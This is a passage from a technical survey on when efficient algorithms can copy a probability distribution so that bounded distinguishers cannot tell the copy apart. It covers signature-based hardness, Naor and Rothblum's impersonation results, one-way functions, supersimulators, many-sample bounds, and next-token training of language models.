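$$\Pr\big[y\in\Psi^{-1}(\Psi(X))\,\cup\,\Lambda\big]\ge 1-\exp\!\big(-N^{\Omega(1)}\big)$$

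where N is the number of spins. In words, the output almost always either carries a message from the training samples or encodes an invalid signature. Risteski and Vuong call these outcomes memorizing and hallucinating. The target itself almost never does either, since it gives Λ an exponentially small probability and has far too many messages to repeat one by chance. The total variation distance between the copy and the target is therefore practically 1.

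The theorem compares messages rather than whole strings because a copier can easily make many new strings that carry old messages. It can flip a few spins in a block without changing the block's majority, and in some signature schemes anyone can turn one valid signature into another on the same message.

The theorem also rules out *sample amplification*, a weaker goal in which an algorithm receives k samples and must return a larger set that looks like independent draws. Any k + 1 valid outputs with different messages would include at least one new message, and its signature would be a forgery.

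An efficient distinguisher can detect both failures. It recovers the public key from the training samples by taking majorities, then applies the four-step test above. In a generative adversarial network, an efficient discriminator with access to the training data could therefore always detect the generator's failure.

This theorem depends on new valid outputs being forgeries, so it does not explain why language models also memorize and hallucinate. A model can write a new grammatical sentence without forging anything, though the theorem might apply to text that contains real signatures or similar codes.

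### The Diffie–Hellman assumption

Risteski and Vuong use a signature scheme that Waters published in 2005. Its security depends on the computational Diffie–Hellman (CDH) problem, which is to compute $g^{\alpha\beta}$ given g, $g^\alpha$ and $g^\beta$ in some group. For example, modulo 23, suppose g = 2 and the other two numbers are 8 and 9. Since 8 = 2³ and 9 is the remainder of 2⁵, the answer is the remainder of 2¹⁵, which is 16. In a group this small, one can find the exponents by trial and error. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in suitable large groups.

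Waters's scheme also needs a *pairing*, an efficient map e with $e(u^a,v^b)=e(u,v)^{ab}$. With a pairing, a proposed answer z to the CDH problem is easy to check, because z is correct exactly when $e(g,z)=e(g^\alpha,g^\beta)$. In the scheme, $g^\alpha$ and $g^\beta$ are part of the public key and $g^{\alpha\beta}$ is the secret key. A signature multiplies the secret key by a random factor that depends on the message, and anyone can use the pairing to verify the signature without learning the secret key. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that Sweke and colleagues used is false in such groups, because it requires correct answers to be hard to recognise.

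If CDH is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm, no polynomial-time copier can copy the Ising models. If CDH is hard even for algorithms that take somewhat less than exponential time, as many cryptographers believe, then copiers with that much time and that many samples also fail. A large quantum computer could solve CDH.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether CDH is among them. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards include signature schemes, and the simple target that prints signed messages could use one of them. The Ising result would need a scheme whose signer produces a nearly uniform distribution over valid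 pairs, and the alternatives that Risteski and Vuong list also use pairings.

### When only one party can check

Often only someone with a secret can check an output. A bank can check the codes from a customer's security device because the bank and the device share a key. In *Learning to Impersonate* (2006), Naor and Rothblum studied how well an outsider can copy such a device. Alice and Bob share a secret, which Alice uses to judge whether messages come from Bob. Eve sees all the messages and knows their algorithms, but not the secret. She wants to send a message that Alice will accept as Bob's.

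Bob may keep private notes, flip coins and change his behaviour over time. After each of his messages, Eve can either keep watching or stop and propose a distribution for the next one. She succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, her proposal is within total variation distance ε of the distribution that Alice expects, given the secret and all past messages. If Eve succeeds, no test can give Alice an advantage above ε on that message, however much computing power Alice has.

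Naor and Rothblum compare Eve with Alice, who does not see Bob's private notes. Eve could not match someone who did see them, because Bob could flip coins in one round, write down the results and announce them in the next.

Suppose first that Eve has unlimited computing power, so she can compute the probability of each possible secret given the messages so far. Before each new message from Bob, she checks whether there is a group of secrets, with total probability at least 1 − δ/2, that all give the same distribution for that message to within ε. If there is, she picks a secret from the group, proposes its distribution and stops. If not, the likely secrets give different distributions, so she will learn something about which one is right from Bob's message.

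Naor and Rothblum prove that in this case the message lowers the entropy of the secret, which measures Eve's uncertainty in bits, by at least ε²δ/32 on average. If S is the set of possible secrets, the entropy is at most log|S| to begin with. An individual message can raise it, but with probability at least 1 − δ/2, Eve stops within

$$\frac{64\,\log|S|}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

rounds. For a 128-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 82 million rounds. Many schemes would fail much sooner against an unlimited Eve. If Bob uses a 128-bit key to answer each public challenge with a 128-bit code, two rounds usually leave only one key that fits.

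Some Bobs take a long time to copy. Naor and Rothblum describe one who sends 0 in almost every round, but in each round has a 2δ chance, depending on the secret, of announcing the secret instead. Until he does, any prediction Eve makes has a 2δ chance of being badly wrong, and she may have to wait on the order of 1/δ rounds. In PAC learning, a few repetitions can turn a learner that often fails into one that rarely does. This example shows that a few repetitions cannot do the same for impersonation.

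### When Eve must be efficient

If one-way functions exist, an efficient Eve cannot impersonate every efficient Bob. Bob can use the shared secret as the seed of a pseudorandom generator and send its output block by block. Random bits would fool any efficient outsider, but Alice can compute the next block herself and would reject them. The earlier circuit with a pseudorandom function's key built in checks outputs in the same way. In authentication the person checking normally has the key, so this kind of check is realistic there, even though it may seem contrived as a test of a copy.

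Naor and Rothblum also prove the converse. If there are no one-way functions, including functions that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths, then an efficient Eve can impersonate any efficient Bob. As in Xiao's proof, efficient procedures can then be inverted. Eve inverts the one that draws a secret and runs Bob, which gives her a random secret that could have produced the messages so far, so she no longer has to list all the possible secrets.

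To decide when to stop, Eve also tests whether a typical secret's prediction is close to the average prediction over all likely secrets. She does this by inverting a second procedure, which flips a hidden bit and draws the next message from the average prediction if the bit is 0 and from one secret's prediction if it is 1. If the two distributions are far apart, she can often tell from the recovered bit which one a message came from. This test is less precise than the unlimited Eve's comparison, and the number of rounds rises to the order of $\log|S|/(\varepsilon^4\delta^2)$.

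### When the two standards differ

The hidden-bit method also shows when total variation distance and efficient distinguishers can disagree. Let D₀ and D₁ be efficiently samplable distributions at total variation distance ε. Consider a procedure that flips a fair bit b and prints a sample from $D_b$. Given an output v, the probability that b was 0 is

$$\frac{D_0(v)}{D_0(v)+D_1(v)}$$

If one-way functions do not exist, a distinguisher can invert this procedure many times and take the majority of the recovered bits. For example, if D₀ gives v three times the probability that D₁ does, about three quarters of the recovered bits are 0. The majority therefore indicates which distribution makes v more likely, and answering with that distribution is the best possible test, by the definition of total variation distance. The majority may be wrong for outputs that the two distributions make almost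 equally likely, but these contribute little to the distance. The distinguisher's advantage can therefore be brought within one over any polynomial of ε.

Goldreich proved in 1990 that distributions of this kind can be far apart yet indistinguishable only if one-way functions exist. His proof required a large gap between the distance and the best advantage of any efficient distinguisher. Naor and Rothblum showed that any noticeable gap is enough. For instance, if two such distributions are at distance 1/2 and no efficient distinguisher has an advantage above 1/100, one-way functions exist.

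For efficiently samplable targets and copies, the weaker standard differs from total variation distance only if one-way functions exist. If they don't, efficient copiers can already get close in total variation distance to almost all targets that an efficient process generates, so the weaker standard doesn't make copying any easier. If they do exist, the weaker standard makes the pseudorandom target easy to copy, but it doesn't make every efficient target copyable, because secure signatures also exist and targets that output signed messages remain hard to copy.

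This conclusion applies when the distinguishers include all efficient algorithms and the target is efficient. With a narrower class of distinguishers, the standards can differ without any assumption, as they did for distinguishers that read only two bits. Outcome indistinguishability also allows targets that no efficient program could simulate, and the inversion argument does not cover those.

### Later equivalences

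Naor and Rothblum's Eve has to know Bob's algorithm. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, showed that keeping the algorithm secret would not protect Alice and Bob if one-way functions do not exist. (Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP problems are hard on average but one-way functions do not exist.) Their Eve assumes that a random program produced the messages so far, and predicts what such a program would print next. Short programs carry more weight because a random string is more likely to begin with one. Choosing a random program that fits the messages is another inversion problem, so without one-way functions Eve can do it efficiently.

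This Eve also needs fewer rounds, on the order of $\log|S|/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$. For a 128-bit secret, with ε = δ = 0.1 and hidden constants of 1, that is 128,000 rounds, compared with 128 million for Naor and Rothblum's efficient Eve. Before she starts, she can pick at random the round in which she will impersonate Bob. This works because Bob can surprise her in only a small fraction of the rounds, so a random round is unlikely to be one of them. Naor and Rothblum had written that Eve must use her knowledge of Bob's algorithm to decide when to stop, since Bob might suddenly start using his secret in any round.

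Hirahara and Nanashima also proved that copying and prediction depend on the same assumption. If one-way functions do not exist, efficient algorithms can copy efficiently samplable targets from independent samples and predict labels nearly as well as the best possible rule. Both results hold on average over targets that an efficient process generates. If one-way functions exist, both tasks are hard in general. Xiao and Chen's examples, in which generating is easier than predicting, are compatible with this equivalence because they concern particular classes of targets.

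Hiroka, Hsieh and Morimae (2025), in *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography*, added *proper* copying to the list. The copiers discussed so far may output any efficient program, but a proper copier must name a member of the target's own family, for instance by giving a key for the pseudorandom function. Proper copying is harder for any particular family, but Hiroka and colleagues proved that hard cases of either kind of copying exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

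Their main result concerns targets that run on quantum computers, and it replaces one-way functions with *one-way puzzles*. A quantum algorithm generates such a puzzle together with an answer, but no efficient quantum algorithm can find an acceptable answer from the puzzle alone. Proper copying of quantum targets is hard on average if and only if one-way puzzles exist. These puzzles might exist even if one-way functions do not, so some quantum targets could be hard to copy even if efficient algorithms can copy nearly all classical ones. However, the theorem leaves open whether an efficient distinguisher could detect a bad copy of a quantum target, because it defines error by total variation distance and because checking the answer to a one-way puzzle may take unlimited time.

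## How strong a distinguisher a copy can withstand

In the last two sections, every polynomial-time algorithm counted as efficient. But an actual copy has a definite size, as does each distinguisher that tests it. A copy that passes every test by circuits of a million gates may fail a test by a circuit of ten million. A distinguisher can also become stronger without growing, by choosing its own inputs or collecting more samples.

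### The regularity lemma

The basic result on size predates outcome indistinguishability by more than a decade. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008) proved that every function, however complex, has a copy with O(s/ε²) gates that no distinguisher with at most s gates can tell from the original with advantage above ε on uniformly random inputs. This is the bound given earlier in this report for distinguishers with no access to the copy, and the proof uses the correction loop.

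Researchers call this the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma, after Szemerédi's regularity lemma, by which any large, dense graph can be split into a small number of parts between which the edges look random. A weaker version of Szemerédi's lemma, by Frieze and Kannan, is the special case of the result of Trevisan and colleagues in which each distinguisher checks whether a random edge runs between two chosen sets of vertices.

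Trevisan and colleagues also considered targets that output whole strings. Suppose the target gives no n-bit string more than 2ᵈ times its probability under the uniform distribution. Then some circuit of size s · poly(1/ε, 2ᵈ) generates strings that no s-gate distinguisher can tell from the target's with advantage above ε. This bound on circuit size is modest for a target that is uniform over half of all strings, where d is 1, but useless for one that is uniform over a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ fraction of them, where d is 100. The copier with only positive examples had the same difficulty.

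In all these results, the copy is larger than the distinguishers it fools. Chen, Chung and Liao showed in 2018 that a copy built by running distinguishers as black boxes must run them on the order of 1/ε² times. Their result does not rule out a smaller copy built another way.

### A target that defeats every copy of a given size

Trevisan and colleagues showed that, for some targets, a distinguisher slightly larger than the copy can tell the two apart, whatever the copy's structure. For almost any size W, there are a target and a distinguisher with about nW gates, up to logarithmic factors, such that the distinguisher has advantage above 1/3 against every copy with at most W gates. Hu and colleagues write out the proof, which is a counting argument.

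There are at most $2^{O(W\log W)}$ circuits with W gates. Let t be a large constant times W log W, and pick a function f at random from a family whose values on any t inputs behave like independent coin flips. (For example, f can output one bit of a polynomial with t random coefficients.) For any one copy, the probability that f matches the copy's outcomes on at least 2/3 of the inputs is $2^{-\Omega(t)}$. Multiplied by the number of possible copies, this is still below 1, so some f in the family matches every copy of size W less than 2/3 of the time. With this f as the target, the distinguisher computes f(x) and answers 1 if the outcome agrees, which always happens on the target's data.

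This argument needs no cryptographic assumption. The distinguisher is the target's program with a comparison added, like the earlier circuit with a key built in. The target's program is also a perfect copy, and it is only about n times larger than W. So the counterexample rules out copies somewhat smaller than the target, but it does not rule out a copy of the same size.

### Copies that fool larger distinguishers

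The counterexample fixes the size of the copy first and then chooses a target to defeat it. Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, reverse the order. Take any target with yes-or-no outcomes, any exponent c and any error ε. There is a size s, and a copy with at most s gates, such that every distinguisher with up to $s^c$ gates has advantage at most ε. The size may depend on the target, but it always satisfies

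$$n\le s\le n^{\,c^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$$

and this range is the same for every target. Dwork and Tankala call such a copy a *supersimulator*.

Both results can hold because the counterexample rules out only the size W for one particular target, and other sizes may work. Suppose the target is a pseudorandom function with its key built in, and it has n⁵ gates. Predicting 1/2 takes almost no gates, but with c = 100 and s = n, the distinguishers may have n¹⁰⁰ gates, and one of them contains the key and can tell the target from 1/2. At s = n⁵, however, the target's own program is a supersimulator. At the other extreme is a function chosen at random from all functions on n bits. When n is large, no circuit with n¹⁰⁰ gates predicts its values noticeably better than guessing, so predicting 1/2 is already a supersimulator at s = n. The theorem is nontrivial for targets between these extremes, which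 are too complex for an exact copy of polynomial size but still have some structure that circuits can detect.

The shortest proof reuses the correction loop, except that the distinguishers in each round may have up to $s^c$ gates, where s is the current size of the copy. If none of them has advantage above ε, the current copy is a supersimulator. Otherwise the loop corrects the copy. The earlier limit of 1/(4ε²) corrections still holds, because it does not depend on the size of the distinguishers. Dwork and Tankala point out that this construction was already implicit in the work on code access.

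Their second proof comes from graph theory and gives a better idea of why supersimulators exist. It builds a sequence of copies h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Each new copy fools distinguishers much larger than the previous copy, and is also calibrated, meaning that the inputs with prediction v have outcome 1 at a rate of about v. If Φᵢ is the mean squared error of hᵢ, then

$$\mathbb E\big[(h_i-h_{i+1})^2\big]\approx\Phi_i-\Phi_{i+1}$$

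This holds because the errors of hᵢ₊₁ are nearly uncorrelated with hᵢ, which is small enough to serve as a distinguisher against hᵢ₊₁, and with hᵢ₊₁ itself, because it is calibrated.

The squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so at least one of the first 1/α steps lowers it by no more than α. The smaller and larger copies at that step nearly agree, so the smaller one must pass all the tests that the larger one was built to pass, with an error of about √α. Therefore, if making a copy vastly larger would barely improve its accuracy, the copy can already withstand vastly larger distinguishers. For an error of 0.1, α has to be about 0.01, so the sequence may need 100 steps.

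### How large a supersimulator can be

In the first proof, a correction adds a distinguisher of size $s^c$ to a copy of size s, so the size grows from n to about $n^c$, then to $n^{c^2}$, and so on. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds are as follows:

| Error ε | Most corrections | Bound on s for c = 2 | Bound on s for c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | $n^{8}$ | $n^{1{,}000{,}000}$ |
| 0.1 | 24 | $n^{16{,}777{,}216}$ | $n^{10^{48}}$ |

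Dwork and Tankala's illustration, with c = 100 and ε = 0.1, has an exponent of 10³⁰⁰. Any function on n bits fits in a lookup table with 2ⁿ entries. The last bound in the table of bounds, $n^{10^{48}}$, is smaller than 2ⁿ only if the inputs are longer than 10⁵⁰ bits, so for inputs of any realistic length it is weaker than the trivial bound. The first bound, n⁸, is more useful because with 128-bit inputs it is 2⁵⁶, far below 2¹²⁸, though an error of 0.25 is a low standard. All of these are worst-case bounds. The loop may stop much earlier, and for a random function it stops immediately.

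The theorem also gives no efficient way to find a supersimulator. The copier would need an auditor that could search all circuits with $s^c$ gates, and if one-way functions exist, no efficient auditor can do this. The copier would not know in advance which size suits its target, either. If the target is a polynomial-size program, the theorem adds little, since the target's own program is already a perfect copy.

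Supersimulators have been more useful in proofs. Dwork and Tankala use them to describe what a small circuit can test about an unknown function from m random labeled inputs. Any property that an s-gate circuit can test this way is close to one that depends only on the function's average over each part of some fixed partition of the inputs. A circuit of size $2^{O(m)}s$ can compute which part an input belongs to. The number of parts can be doubly exponential in m, so the result is informative only for very small samples.

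### Querying the copy and querying the target

A distinguisher with oracle access can query the copy, but it still judges outcomes for randomly drawn inputs. A distinguisher is much stronger if it can choose an input and receive the outcome for it from whichever it is testing, the target or the copy. Hu and colleagues call this *entry access*.

For a deterministic target f, let $D_x$ be the distinguisher that queries the outcome at x and outputs it. If the copy gives outcome 1 at x with probability q, the advantage of $D_x$ is |f(x) − q|. If every $D_x$ has advantage at most ε < 1/2, the copy's predictions are within ε of f at every input, so rounding them recovers f exactly.

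Hu and colleagues prove that a copier that can do this for every possible f must, in the worst case, query every input. If f is chosen at random and the copier skips some input x, f(x) is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given everything the copier has seen, so any prediction the copy makes there is off by at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. With 128-bit inputs, the copier would need 2¹²⁸ queries.

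This standard is stricter than closeness in total variation distance on random inputs. For example, a program might answer 1 to a single 128-bit password and 0 to every other input. A copy that always answers 0 is at distance 2⁻¹²⁸ from this program, but a distinguisher that queries the password has advantage 1.

Pseudorandom functions withstand queries on any input, even by distinguishers that use far more computation than the function does. This is consistent with the theorem because a pseudorandom function imitates a *random* function, while the target of Hu and colleagues is one fixed function, which always gives the same answer at x. At any given x, a random function returns 1 with probability 1/2, and so does a pseudorandom function with a random key, so $D_x$ has no advantage.

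A copy can sometimes withstand queries from distinguishers that have no information about the target. If the target is a pseudorandom function with a secret key, the copier can pick its own key and offer the resulting function as the copy. No such distinguisher can efficiently tell the two functions apart. But anyone who has one correct pair (x, f(x)) that the copier has not seen, such as a previous user of the target, can query the copy at x and compare its output with f(x). If the outputs are long, this exposes the copy almost every time.

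### More samples

If every s-gate distinguisher has advantage at most ε on one sample, then every s-gate distinguisher has advantage at most kε on k samples, by the earlier argument of swapping samples one at a time. With ε = 0.01 and k = 100, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

One remedy is to build the copy with a smaller ε. To keep a distinguisher's advantage on 100 samples below 0.1, the copier can aim for ε = 0.001 on one sample. By the regularity lemma, the copy then needs about a million times as many gates as the distinguishers, compared with about 100 times as many if the distinguishers see only one sample.

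The bound kε can also be far too pessimistic, because the advantage on one sample does not determine how quickly further samples help. *Products of Distinguisher Hulls* (Steinberger and Zhang, 2026) gives a small example that can be described with coins. In the first pair, one coin lands heads 3/4 of the time and the other 1/4. In the second pair, one coin always lands heads and the other is fair. A single flip gives the best distinguisher an advantage of 1/2 for either pair. With two flips, the advantage is still 1/2 for the first pair but rises to 3/4 for the second, because one tail rules out the coin that always lands heads.

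The same thing happens with small errors. Suppose one copy matches its target perfectly, except that 1% of the time it prints a string the target never prints. Another target is a fair coin, and its copy lands heads 51% of the time. Both copies have a one-sample distance of 0.01 from their targets.

| Samples | Bound kε | Telltale string | 51% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
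| 10,000 | none | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The *Hellinger distance* accounts for the difference. Its square is

$$d_H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_v\Big(\sqrt{P(v)}-\sqrt{Q(v)}\Big)^2$$

and for distinguishers with unlimited computing power, the number of samples needed for a constant advantage is proportional to $1/d_H^2$. That is about 200 for the telltale string and 20,000 for the coin.

### Many samples and limited computation

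A distinguisher with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$ on k samples, which gives the 0.63 in the table for ε = 0.01 and k = 100. Halevi and Rabin in 2008, and Geier in 2022 with better parameters, proved nearly the same bound for efficient distinguishers, with a small extra error and the requirement that the one-sample guarantee hold against somewhat larger circuits. So a copy with ε = 0.01 keeps some protection over 100 samples. This bound also depends only on the one-sample advantage, so it is the same for the coin and the telltale string.

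Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, found a way to do so. Their proof starts with a guessing game in which a fair coin decides whether a string comes from the target or the copy, and a predictor estimates from the string which one it came from. A multicalibrated predictor sorts the strings into about 1/ε levels, and within each level small circuits can barely tell the target's strings from the copy's.

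The proof then replaces the target and the copy with two stand-in distributions. Each stand-in produces every level as often as its original did, but within a level both stand-ins draw strings from the same mixture. No s-gate circuit can distinguish a stand-in from its original with advantage above ε. The two stand-ins differ only in how often each level occurs, and a circuit can compute the level.

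This gives upper and lower bounds on the distinguishing advantage. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total variation distance between $k$ samples from one stand-in and $k$ samples from the other. Given $k$ samples, an $s$-gate distinguisher has an advantage of at most $\Delta_k + 2k\varepsilon$. Somewhat larger circuits achieve $\Delta_k - 2k\varepsilon$ by computing the level of each sample and applying the best statistical test to the levels. When the error terms are small, the number of samples needed for a constant advantage is proportional to $1/d_H^2$, where $d_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the stand-ins.

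For example, suppose a target prints a bit that is 1 with probability 0.51, followed by a random x and f(x), where f is a pseudorandom function with a secret key. The copy prints only fair random bits. A distinguisher with unlimited computing power needs one sample, because it can check whether the last part is f(x) for some key. Distinguishers that cannot detect f cannot tell the target from a 51% coin followed by random bits, so they need on the order of 20,000 samples, as they would to tell a 51% coin from a fair one.

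The larger circuits in this theorem have size $O(sk/\varepsilon^6)$ plus a polynomial in k/ε. Dwork and Tankala reduce the first term to $O(sk/\varepsilon^2)$. Their predictor has to be multiaccurate and calibrated overall, but not calibrated within each group. If h(z) is its estimated probability that sample z came from the copy, the test chooses the copy when the product of h(z) over the k samples is larger than the product of 1 − h(z). For k = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the first term falls from 10²⁶ · s to 10¹⁰ · s if the hidden constants are 1.

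A gap remains, because the upper bound covers circuits of size s while the matching test is larger. Dwork and Tankala close this gap with supersimulators, which make both bounds apply to circuits of the same size. As before, that size depends on the pair of distributions and can be up to $k^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ times s. For k = 100 and ε = 0.001, with a hidden constant of 1, the factor is 10 to the power of two million.

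Steinberger and Zhang describe each test by its probabilities of outputting 1 on the target's data and on the copy's data. The advantage is only the difference between these probabilities, so it does not capture the contrast between the two pairs of coins. They prove that the pairs of probabilities achievable by one-sample circuits with $O(sk^2/\eta^2)$ gates limit the pairs that s-gate circuits can achieve on k samples, up to an error of η in each probability. With k = 100 and η = 0.1, the one-sample circuits are about a million times larger than the k-sample circuits.

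These newer results apply to circuits with facts hardwired into them, and Geier's bound also covers fixed algorithms. None of the results provides an efficient way to find the best test. Someone checking a real copy can therefore use the theorems to relate one-sample and many-sample guarantees, but still needs evidence that the one-sample guarantee holds.

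## Language models trained on next-token prediction

The correction loop needs an auditor to find distinguishers, but developers train language models without one. They adjust a network until it gives high probability to the token (a word or part of one) that comes next in a large body of text. Cao and Vempala (2025) proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that this procedure can also produce a model whose output no small distinguisher can tell from the training text. That text could be another model's output, so the theorem is relevant to copying a model.

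### The loss and the distinguishers

Suppose every text has n tokens. The copy q gives each token $x_i$ a probability that depends on the tokens before it, $x_{<i}$. Training tries to minimize the next-token loss

$$L(q)=-\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log q(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big]$$

where p is the target's distribution over texts and the logarithm is natural. A copy that always gives the true next token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69. Multiplying the loss by n gives the KL divergence between target and copy plus the target's entropy, which the copy cannot change. Lowering the loss by 0.01 therefore lowers the KL divergence by 0.01n.

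A *next-k-token distinguisher* d receives a position i in a text, everything before that position, and the next k tokens. The earlier text always comes from the target. The k tokens come either from the target or from the copy's continuation of the same text. The distinguisher's advantage is

$$a(d)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[d_i(x)\mid x_{<i}=y_{<i}\big]-d_i(y)\Big)\Big]$$

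This is the copy's rate of 1s minus the target's, the reverse of the order used so far. The new order suits a distinguisher that outputs 1 when it detects a mistake. In outcome indistinguishability, the earlier text is the input, the k tokens are the outcome, and the distinguisher has no access to the copy's probabilities. The window limits only how much new text the distinguisher receives, so with k = 10 it can still check whether the next ten tokens close a quotation that opened 5,000 tokens earlier.

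If a copy's loss is within δ of the lowest possible value, Pinsker's inequality alone limits every next-k-token distinguisher to an advantage of at most $\sqrt{k\delta/2}$. With k = 10 and δ = 0.002, the advantage is at most 0.1. But a copy of limited size may never get that close to the minimum. For instance, if part of the text is the output of a pseudorandom function, an efficient copy has to treat that part as random, which raises its loss. The theorem also covers copies whose loss stays far above the minimum.

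### Turning a distinguisher into a lower loss

The proof builds on an idea from Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai's *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022). They wanted to explain why generative adversarial networks had done well on images but not on text.

Minimizing the loss and fooling a distinguisher can seem like different goals. Suppose every model in some family spreads people's ages evenly from 0 to a maximum m. Minimizing the loss forces m up to 119, the age of the oldest living person when the example was written, because any smaller m gives that person's age probability 0 and makes the loss infinite. But the model then puts about 17% of the population at 100 or older, which a simple distinguisher easily detects.

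The conflict disappears if the model can incorporate the distinguisher. If a distinguisher f returns 1 more often on the model's outputs than on the training data, by a margin of a, we can multiply the probability of each output x by $e^{-af(x)}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This makes the outputs on which f returns 1 less likely. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prove that it also lowers the loss by at least a²/2. In the age example, a is about 1/6, so the guaranteed drop is 0.014, and the actual drop is about 0.026. The new model no longer spreads ages evenly, so it is outside the original family, and minimizing the loss within that family could not have found it.

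Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also prove a converse. If a second model has a lower loss than the first, and the probabilities the two give any output differ by at most a constant factor, then comparing those probabilities yields a distinguisher against the first model. Training against a discriminator is therefore an indirect way to lower the loss. They suggest that when the loss is easy to compute, as it is for text, one may as well train a larger model directly.

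Rescaling is a problem for whole texts because it requires a sum over every possible text. If distinguishers instead judge one next token at a time, the sum runs only over the vocabulary. Correcting for a distinguisher with advantage b then lowers the loss by b²/2 per token. Starting from uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens, a copier needs at most about 2,200 such corrections to bring the advantage down to 0.1, provided it is given a distinguisher for each one.

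A copy that passes all one-token tests of a given size may still fail a ten-token test of the same size. The earlier swapping argument turns a ten-token distinguisher into a one-token distinguisher with a tenth of the advantage. But the new distinguisher must run the copy to fill in the rest of the window, so it is larger than the copy.

### Reweighting blocks of k tokens

Cao and Vempala therefore work with k tokens directly. A k-token window can start at any position, so most windows overlap, and one cannot reweight overlapping windows independently. One could reweight a single window, but the gain would not grow with the length of the text, so longer texts would need more corrections.

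They sort the starting positions into k groups by their remainder when divided by k. Within a group, the windows follow one another without overlapping. The distinguisher's advantage is a weighted average of its advantages on the k groups, so it has at least the average advantage α on some group. The copier reweights every block in that group:

$$q'(\text{block}\mid\text{earlier text})=\frac{q(\text{block}\mid\text{earlier text})\;e^{-\alpha d}}{Z}$$

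Here d is the distinguisher's answer on the block, and Z rescales the probabilities. By the same calculation as in the 2022 paper, each block lowers the KL divergence by at least α² − α²/2 = α²/2 on average. The group contains at least n/(2k) blocks, so the total reduction is at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2 n}{4k}$$

which is a drop in loss of at least α²/(4k) per token.

For example, suppose the target prints each random bit twice, as in 00 11 11 00, and the copy prints independent fair bits. Let k = 2, and let the distinguisher answer 1 when the next two bits differ. On windows that line up with the pairs, it answers 1 half the time for the copy and never for the target, an advantage of 1/2. On windows that straddle two pairs, its advantage is 0, so the average is α = 1/4. Reweighting the windows that line up multiplies the probability of unequal pairs by $e^{-1/4}$, or about 0.78, before rescaling.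 The copy then prints equal pairs 56% of the time instead of 50%, and its loss falls by 0.059 per token, well above the guaranteed 0.008.

The corrected copy still has to print one token at a time. To find the probability of the next token, it must add up the reweighted probabilities of every block consistent with the tokens printed so far. With a block length of k = 10, there are 1,024 possible blocks if each token is a bit, but about 10⁴⁷ if tokens come from a vocabulary of 50,000.

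Cao and Vempala show how a *recurrent neural network* can do this. Such a network reads a text token by token and stores its memory in some of its nodes. Trying out a block changes that memory, so the network must restore it before trying the next one. Cao and Vempala duplicate only the memory nodes, because duplicating the whole network would also work but would double its size with every correction. Only one of the two sets of memory nodes has to carry over to the next correction, so the memory grows by a fixed amount each time, and the size of the whole network grows with the square of the number of corrections. The running time grows much faster, because each correction multiplies it by roughly k times the number of possible blocks.

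### Why a stalled loss means that the copy passes

So far the copier still needs a distinguisher for each correction. The main idea of the theorem is that the distinguisher only has to exist. Consider a series of size limits, each just large enough to fit one more correction than the last, and let $L_i$ be the lowest loss that any network within the i-th limit can reach. If some distinguisher had advantage α against the best network at step i, correcting that network would produce one that fits within the next limit and has a loss lower by α²/(4k). Therefore

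$$L_{i+1}\le L_i-\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

If the lowest loss falls by less than ε²/(4k) from one step to the next, no allowed distinguisher has advantage ε or more against the best network at the smaller size. The copier doesn't need to find a distinguisher or know what the distinguishers test for.

The loss cannot keep falling by that much. A network that guesses uniformly has a loss of log|Σ|, where |Σ| is the vocabulary size, and no network has a loss below 0. So at most 4k log|Σ|/ε² steps can have a larger drop. Dwork and Tankala's second proof that supersimulators exist has a similar form but uses squared error instead of the loss.

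Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, had already used this argument for yes-or-no predictions. They showed that a network with the lowest squared error for its size is multicalibrated against all networks with s nodes, except at a limited number of sizes. For s = 100 and a multicalibration error of 0.1, there are at most 10,200 exceptions. Their distinguishers also receive the copy's prediction as input, unlike those of Cao and Vempala. For a simpler family of predictors, functions that depend on only a few input bits, Błasiok and colleagues constructed cases with about as many exceptions as the bound allows, so the exceptions are not just a weakness of the proof.

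### The procedure with ε = 0.1 and k = 10

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the copy should withstand distinguishers with up to 1,000 nodes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a random whole number j between 43,279 and 476,071. It sets the size of the network, which is about 17 · (1,000 + 10) · j² nodes.
2. Find the network of that size with the lowest possible loss.
3. Do the same for j + 1.
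4. If the loss fell by less than ε²/(4k) = 0.00025 per token, output the smaller network. Otherwise, continue with the next size.

A drop of 0.00025 corresponds to raising the probability of each true next token only from, say, 0.1 to 0.100025. At most 43,279 steps can have a larger drop, and the range in step 1 contains about ten times as many numbers, so with probability at least 0.9 the procedure stops after training just two networks.

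The two networks differ in size by less than 0.005%. Developers compare models that differ far more, such as the versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Even when loss drops clearly between two such versions, a small distinguisher may not be able to detect the smaller one, because the drop may be spread over a great many steps.

The table shows how the requirements change with k and ε, again for 50,000 tokens and distinguishers with 1,000 nodes.

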